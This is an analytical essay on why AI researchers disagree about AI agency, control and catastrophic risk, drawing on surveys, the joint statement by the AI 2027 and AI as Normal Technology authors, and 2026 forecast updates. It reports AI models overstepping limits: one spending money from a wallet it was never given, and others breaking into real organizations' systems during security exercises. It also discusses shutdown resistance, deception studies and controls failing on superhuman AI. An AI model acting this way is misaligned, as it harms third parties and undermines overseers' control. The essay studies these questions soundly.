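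Safety researchers and academics disagree more about control than about whether AI will have goals. They differ only modestly on the two statements most directly about agency. On whether future AIs will be tools, safety researchers averaged 2.57, not far below the neutral answer of 3, and academics averaged 3.09. On self-preservation drives, all three groups were within 0.36 points of one another. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.64 points on whether we can always turn AIs off, and by 1.70 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

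The safety researchers' means are not very reliable. All nine are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. If one of the seven had strongly agreed that future AIs will be tools instead of strongly disagreeing, the mean would have risen by 0.57 points, more than the gap between safety researchers and academics on that statement. The result for turning AIs off is more reliable, since a mean of 1.29 is possible only if at least five of the seven strongly disagreed.

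Two other statements suggest that timelines matter. Safety researchers mostly rejected the idea that AGI is too far away to worry about, and they were more inclined than the others to think that existing methods can produce it. The wider field seems to share the academics' doubts about current methods. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

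### Missing concepts

Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the answers for the safety concepts, leaving out people who said they knew "a little".

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
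| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, but Field's abstract incorrectly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

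An excellent AI researcher may not know specialized terms from another branch of the field. More than 40 percent of respondents were also unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning courses. More surprisingly, a third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it.

Not knowing a concept is different from using a word in a conflicting sense. A person who has never come across instrumental convergence is missing an argument and needs to be taught it, not just given a definition. Explaining the concept gives them a reason to expect that an AI will resist shutdown. If they change their forecast as a result, they have learned something about the world, or at least think they have.

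People can also accept the idea without knowing its name. Although 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs. But the statement said that such drives will "spontaneously emerge", which may have put off some people who accept instrumental convergence, since the robot in Russell's coffee example had no drive to survive.

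### Does familiarity cause concern?

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were somewhat more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence at least that well, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools, compared with 41 percent of the others, a difference of only two or three people. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better also tended to be less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

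Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, teaching people the concepts should make them more concerned. But concern could just as easily lead to familiarity, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Someone who joins a safety fellowship, for example, is usually already concerned and learns the vocabulary as part of the job.

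Interviews with 25 researchers suggest that people's views both draw them to the leading AI companies and are shaped by working there. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that "deep believers" often leave academia for these companies, so some people were convinced before they arrived. Once there, they see progress up close and take part in regular discussions that their managers encourage. A PhD student said that an academic who raises the same ideas risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics pointed out that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

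In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several new technologies, and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, which served as a baseline, was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers liked Russell's text best. Respondents were very slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the baseline.

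Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect much. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a real difference of half a point on the five-point scale. Five minutes of reading is also a weak substitute for learning a subject.

Two other findings are stronger evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity explains most skepticism. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration listed instrumental convergence among the other side's best arguments, but their risk estimates stayed very low. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as respondents overall. Unfamiliarity probably explains some individual opinions, but people can evidently be unworried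 when they know the subject well, or fairly worried when they have thought little about it.

### Is "tool or agent" a dispute about words?

Suppose someone tells a program to book the cheapest flight, and the program opens a second email account to claim a discount for new customers. One person calls the program a tool because a human gave it the goal, while another calls it an agent because nobody told it to open the account. They agree about everything that happened, so they disagree only about what "tool" and "agent" mean.

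Field's statement that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" is open to this kind of misunderstanding. A respondent might agree with it because they think people will always choose AI's goals, yet still expect AI to pursue those goals in ways that nobody wants. The statement also doesn't mention a date. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI first helps programmers and gradually becomes able to do research by itself. For them, whether AI is a tool or an agent depends partly on the year. Two people who agree about this path could rate the statement differently if one is thinking of 2027 and the other of 2050.

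Chalmers's test suggests dropping both words and asking what the systems will do:

- **Planning.** If someone gives an AI system a task and leaves it alone for a day, will it choose and carry out steps that nobody specified?
- **Shutdown.** If switching the system off would stop it finishing, will it try to prevent that, even after people have told it not to?
- **Instructions.** If the system can't finish with the money, data or access it has been given, will it take more without permission?

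People who answer yes to all three may still call the system a tool, but they cannot use that label to argue that it will be easy to control. People who answer differently have a substantive disagreement. The answers for a single system can also be mixed. For example, it might plan for days and still stop at once when asked.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) divide the subject in a similar way in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as agency, self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. In their scheme, agency has several parts, including how autonomous a system is and how complex its goals are, so a system can have more or less of it. They judged six of the eight properties, including agency and self-preservation,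 "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports them but has serious weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. The evidence on replication was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself, leaned slightly against it.

Researchers had often set up artificial situations, which made it hard to tell whether a model that appeared to deceive them was pursuing a goal or only repeating patterns from its training. This looks like a return to the argument over the word "agent", but the two explanations also predict different behavior. If the model has a lasting goal, the deception should appear in unfamiliar situations where nobody has prompted it, whereas a repeated pattern should mostly disappear when the situation changes. Uuk and colleagues found no study that gave strong evidence about behavior outside the laboratory,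 and the newest models they covered date from mid-2025.

### Two cases from 2026

Since then, AI developers have published accounts of models acting outside the laboratory, usually by accident. In one, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June 2026 and used the money to complete its task, though the testers hadn't given it the wallet. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the model's written reasoning, which questions whether it had permission and then concludes that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

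The other case comes from security exercises that Anthropic assessed in September. Its Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems while trying to complete the exercises. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 kept going despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers later reran parts of the episode with altered evidence, it stopped only if the proof was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran the episode.

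These cases partly answer the questions about planning and instructions. The models in the security exercises worked through long tasks without supervision, and models in both cases used access or money that nobody had given them. Neither case tested resistance to shutdown. Some of the Claude models even tried to end their exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task" or of attempts to evade oversight.

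Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool can point out that the models only worked on their assignments, that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and that a properly isolated system would have prevented the security incidents. Someone who sees AI as an uncontrollable agent can reply that instrumental convergence doesn't require a machine to invent its own goals, and that an ordinary assignment was enough to make these models take things that belonged to other people. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the cases don't settle which view is right about much more capable systems.

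Experiments like these let people argue about how often models take harmful actions instead of whether to call them tools or agents. In a recreation of the security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. If that rate keeps falling as models become more capable, people who expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem will have good evidence for their view. For now the comparison is weak, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

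### Agency and risk in the same survey

Despite the title of his paper, Field didn't ask anyone for a probability of catastrophe. Asking whether catastrophic risks are "overstated" is a poor substitute, because the answer depends on whose statements a respondent has in mind. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might agree that it is overstated after reading Yampolskiy and disagree after listening to LeCun. The survey shows that beliefs about agency and attitudes to risk tend to go together, but not how much beliefs about agency contribute to the difference between two risk estimates.

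Larger and more recent surveys don't fill this gap. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues received usable answers from 4,260 AI researchers to a survey that asked what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, compared with 11 percent for malicious use. But these answers don't show how likely the researchers thought human extinction was. Someone could put the chance at 10 percent and still worry most about fraud or unemployment, which are far more likely.

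Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the survey did not define AGI. Only 5 percent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not agree. The written answers contain both of Field's views. One respondent had no worries because AI is "just a software", while another feared that humans would lose power as the "agency, capability, and generality" of AI systems increased. The questionnaire had no item on agency, so the results don't show how common each view is.

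The interviews by Field and colleagues come closer. The interviewers explained terms such as "intelligence explosion" as they came up, and the researchers used them in fairly similar ways. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They still disagreed about when it would happen, whether it would lead to explosive growth and what governments should do. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The researchers did not have to give a probability of catastrophe either.

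Researchers could measure how predictions about AI behavior relate to estimates of risk by describing one system to survey respondents, such as an AI that outperforms the best scientists, and asking how often it would evade a shutdown order or take resources without permission. Respondents would then estimate the probability that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. If those who predicted the same behavior still gave very different probabilities, something else would have to explain the difference, perhaps how well they expect people to respond.

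## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In November 2025, the opposing teams behind AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology published an agreed description of a very capable AI system, a list of things they all expected, and an account of where they still differed. This comes fairly close to testing how far a shared definition narrows the gap between risk estimates, but neither team gave a probability of catastrophe, so the statement can't answer that question. It does show which disagreements remain when both teams have the same system in mind.

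### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Most of it is a detailed story in which AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and one in which they slow down.

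The title *AI 2027* misled some readers. Its authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median estimates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

Twelve days later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a very different forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because after a new method is invented, companies have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. They think people can and should remain in control of AI as a tool, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical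 breakthroughs. They describe what they see as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

Some readers misunderstood the word "normal" to mean "unimportant". In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also acknowledged that many readers who share their outlook find the thesis almost tautological.

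Theahura (2026), a blogger on the other side, makes a similar point about both positions in *AI is not a normal technology*. Anyone who believes that AI can do everything a human can, but better, will conclude almost automatically that no jobs will be left for humans, and anyone who doesn't will conclude that some will. That is a fair account of the argument about jobs, but two people could both expect AI to do everything and still disagree about whether humans would stay in control. The journalist Derek Thompson admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the dispute over "normal" "so much more than a war over a word".

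### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider intelligence a poor measure of what AI could do to the world. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. People today have far more power than people who lived on the savanna, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to tools and knowledge rather than biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI can make people more powerful too.

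This supports a fairly relaxed view of risk, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize it. An AI that worked out a much better way to route aircraft would still need regulators and airlines to act, no matter how much it redesigned itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene however capable the technology becomes. They conclude that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

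The argument is weakest where AI might get power that nobody gave it. A system could steal a password or talk an employee into approving a payment. Anthropic's models gained access to real organizations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be isolated. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, having humans in charge provides much less protection.

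Some definitions of intelligence come close to defining power. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked whether this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that the definition basically equates intelligence with power, and added that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The objection is weaker against Legg and Hutter's formal definition, which averages performance over a vast range of environments, because Stalin's power depended heavily on holding one position in one country.

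If both teams used "power" instead of "intelligence", the AI 2027 team could still express its whole worry, that AI will gain enough power to override people. The change of vocabulary wouldn't settle the teams' disagreement about how readily capability turns into power.

An exchange about "human ability" was more about what the term means. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point, because by human ability they meant what people can do with training, data and tools. Alexander can be right about unaided brains without contradicting them. It remains an open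 question whether AI will clearly beat a well-equipped human team. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a team can already achieve almost all the accuracy that the available data allow, and a forecasting tournament could test this.

### A search for near-term disagreement

The two teams' joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, was published in Asterisk and grew out of a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the statement from conversations with both teams, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

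The 2023 adversarial collaboration had likewise found little near-term disagreement that could explain the gap between its two sides.

The statement says that people mean different things by "strong AGI", "which has caused substantial confusion". It defines the term roughly as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalize to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The definition requires autonomy but leaves open what goals the systems would have, so accepting it doesn't mean conceding that they would be dangerous.

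Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. Much of this agreement follows from the definition of strong AGI. When a machine takes over a task, people can usually move to other tasks that machines do badly. Strong AGI would be at least as good as people at moving to new tasks, so people could no longer adjust this way. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this without expecting strong AGI to arrive within the decade.

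The agreement is also a little looser than it looks. According to a footnote, the AI 2027 authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. The statement defines "strong AGI" but later uses the term loosely to mean AI more important than any other technology ever developed, which it notes that people elsewhere call superintelligence or just AGI.

The table shows the main differences that remained.

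| Question | AI 2027 authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| How will it come about? | AI companies automate AI research, and progress then speeds up dramatically | Through feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | Little about how easily AI can replace people in a job |
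| What if alignment fails? | Other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other controls will help manage the effects |

Both teams use the same definition of strong AGI, so their disagreement over timing can't come from Narayanan and Kapoor demanding more of AGI. If people still outperform the best AI in many jobs in 2075, strong AGI won't exist by then. That puts the two sides at least 40 years apart. The AI 2027 authors disagree among themselves by only a few years. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all somewhat later than their medians when they published the scenario.

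### A property of the system or of the world?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AGI of any kind is a joint property of a system and its environment. They also think nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models, because it will need a feedback loop with the real world. The statement presents these claims together, but the first is mainly about a definition and the second is a prediction.

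An AI accountant might be able to do all of a firm's books where records are digital and the law accepts its signature, but not where records are on paper and the law requires a human signature. Following Chalmers, we could call a system AGI₁ if it could do virtually everything people do, provided it had the same access and legal permissions as people have, and AGI₂ if it could do all this in the world as it actually is. AGI₂ will arrive later than AGI₁ if laws and filing systems need to change first. Two people who agreed about all these facts could disagree only about which system to call AGI.

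The prediction about feedback doesn't follow from this. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but a locksmith with the right measurements can cut the key without visiting the house. Conversely, someone could define AGI purely by what goes on inside the machine and still expect it to need years of experience in hospitals to learn to run one.

The shared definition also makes the environment less important, because strong AGI has to adapt to new situations at least as well as top humans do. A good accountant who moves abroad needs some time to learn the local rules, and strong AGI should need no longer. The remaining dispute is whether an AI can become that adaptable inside a laboratory. Researchers could test this by training a system only on simulated workplaces and then trying it in real ones. If it did as well as a capable new employee, that would be strong evidence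 against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If it needed more data and more training for every new workplace, AI would improve only as fast as companies could provide them.

Where strong AGI can be developed matters a great deal for risk. If it has to learn from being used in thousands of companies and hospitals, people will see many of its mistakes while it is still fairly weak. If a company can build it in secret, outsiders may not find out until it is hard to control. Both teams think a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, but only AI 2027 expects automated research to lead to an explosion in capabilities.

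### Control when alignment fails

Both teams consider alignment unsolved and expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems autonomously run critical infrastructure such as nuclear weapons or data centers.

The two sides disagree about whether controls such as restricted access would still work on much more capable AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think that these controls work for weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and that alignment is therefore essential. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as helpful but put more trust in other controls.

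Some of this disagreement may arise because the two teams are picturing different machines. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control isn't especially hard comes from an essay about AI far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. They consider superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and they think even a gradual route to strong AGI leads to an endpoint beyond what anyone can reasonably plan for. The AI 2027 team is talking about machines at or past that endpoint. Narayanan and Kapoor never say whether restricted access would contain a strong AGI that was trying to get around it, but the definition the two teams share makes it possible to ask them. If they answered no, the disagreement over control would depend largely on whether strong AGI will exist.

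### The shared expectations after a year

Both teams thought that by 2027 or 2028, AI might match or beat human experts on all the capability benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They said it might do so even on all three versions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, mention one sign that this was reasonable. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research on tasks with verifiable answers, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", roughly the judgment to choose promising experiments.

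Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that people can learn little about real jobs from such scores, and some evidence from outside the laboratory supports them. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American economic growth was average and unemployment was still below 5 percent. But *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store. The agent made only two errors, one of which required a person to step in. This kind of unevenness is consistent with the joint statement, since none of its authors would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

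Their expectation about science has fared much worse. They expected that AI would be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Lin (2026), a mathematician, reports in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers on October 6, 2026, and that a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Lin writes that the machines behind these results now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, in the same week as the Riemann proof.

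Whether this already refutes the expectation depends on what "independently" means. An Anthropic mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and a Stanford physicist spent months with GPT-6 Astra on a proposal about quantum gravity. A person's contribution to a discovery can range from very little, if they choose a famous problem and wait for a proof, to a lot, if they spend months rejecting bad ideas. The statement doesn't specify how much human help is too much for a discovery to count as independent, so its authors could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether they were wrong.

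"Science" is ambiguous too. Lin says many experimental scientists feel very differently from mathematicians about how close superintelligence is. If mathematics counts as science, both teams clearly expected too little and were off by more than two years, but their expectation may still hold if a discovery has to involve experiments.

These results are weak evidence about which team is right. The lack of feedback from the physical world should matter least in a field like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for a patient to recover or a regulator to reply. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Their position is consistent, but it is hard to test with news about capabilities. However, they say their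 thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Diverging again in 2026

The AI 2027 authors have compared their scenario with events several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The start of that year was 21 months after publication and the end was 33 months after it, so at 65 percent of the pace:

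Start: 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027

End: 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which would push these dates back. But in April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward their estimate of when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

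By August the team put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In the same update, Lifland and colleagues corrected a misunderstanding within the team. Their published materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The forecasters had been answering different questions, even though they worked together and shared a definition of AGI. From then on, all of them assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible.

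The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7, AI alone would speed up progress about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, AI's contribution to the speed of research had been well behind the scenario's other measures. METR was quite uncertain about its estimate, though, and would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

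All the AI 2027 forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A superhuman AI researcher is not the same as strong AGI, but the update's headline predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the joint statement's expectation that the world in early 2029 will look basically as it did in 2025.

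Narayanan has changed much less. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. When Anthropic published data in September on how much of its research AI had automated, he replied that the data didn't suggest an intelligence explosion was anywhere close. He pointed out that many software teams still need people even though AI now writes nearly all their code. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify clearly, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize but essential.

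Narayanan welcomes this dependence on people because it helps them stay in control. Fully autonomous self-improvement could end the dependence, and he now considers that process a better target for regulation than superintelligence. A year earlier, he and Kapoor explained that they rarely discussed self-improvement because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. He still doesn't think so, but he has moved closer to AI 2027 on where the danger lies.

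So the two sides now have the strongly held near-term disagreement that participants in the 2025 workshop couldn't find. They also promised to develop metrics that would show which future is approaching, but they don't seem to have published any together. Each side is measuring progress where it expects the bottleneck to be. Kapoor and Narayanan's project CRUX tests AI agents on messy real-world tasks, like the iPhone app, and no one from the AI 2027 team co-wrote the paper introducing it. The AI 2027 team mainly tracks progress inside AI companies, such as how much AI speeds up programming.

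A trial with three research teams would test both views. One team would have only AI systems, one only people, and one people working with AI. AI 2027's forecast implies that the AI-only team will soon beat the human-only team. Narayanan's view implies that the mixed team will keep a large advantage over the AI-only team, because people will still be doing something essential. Both could turn out to be right, and the two sides would then have to argue about how much the remaining human contribution slows progress.
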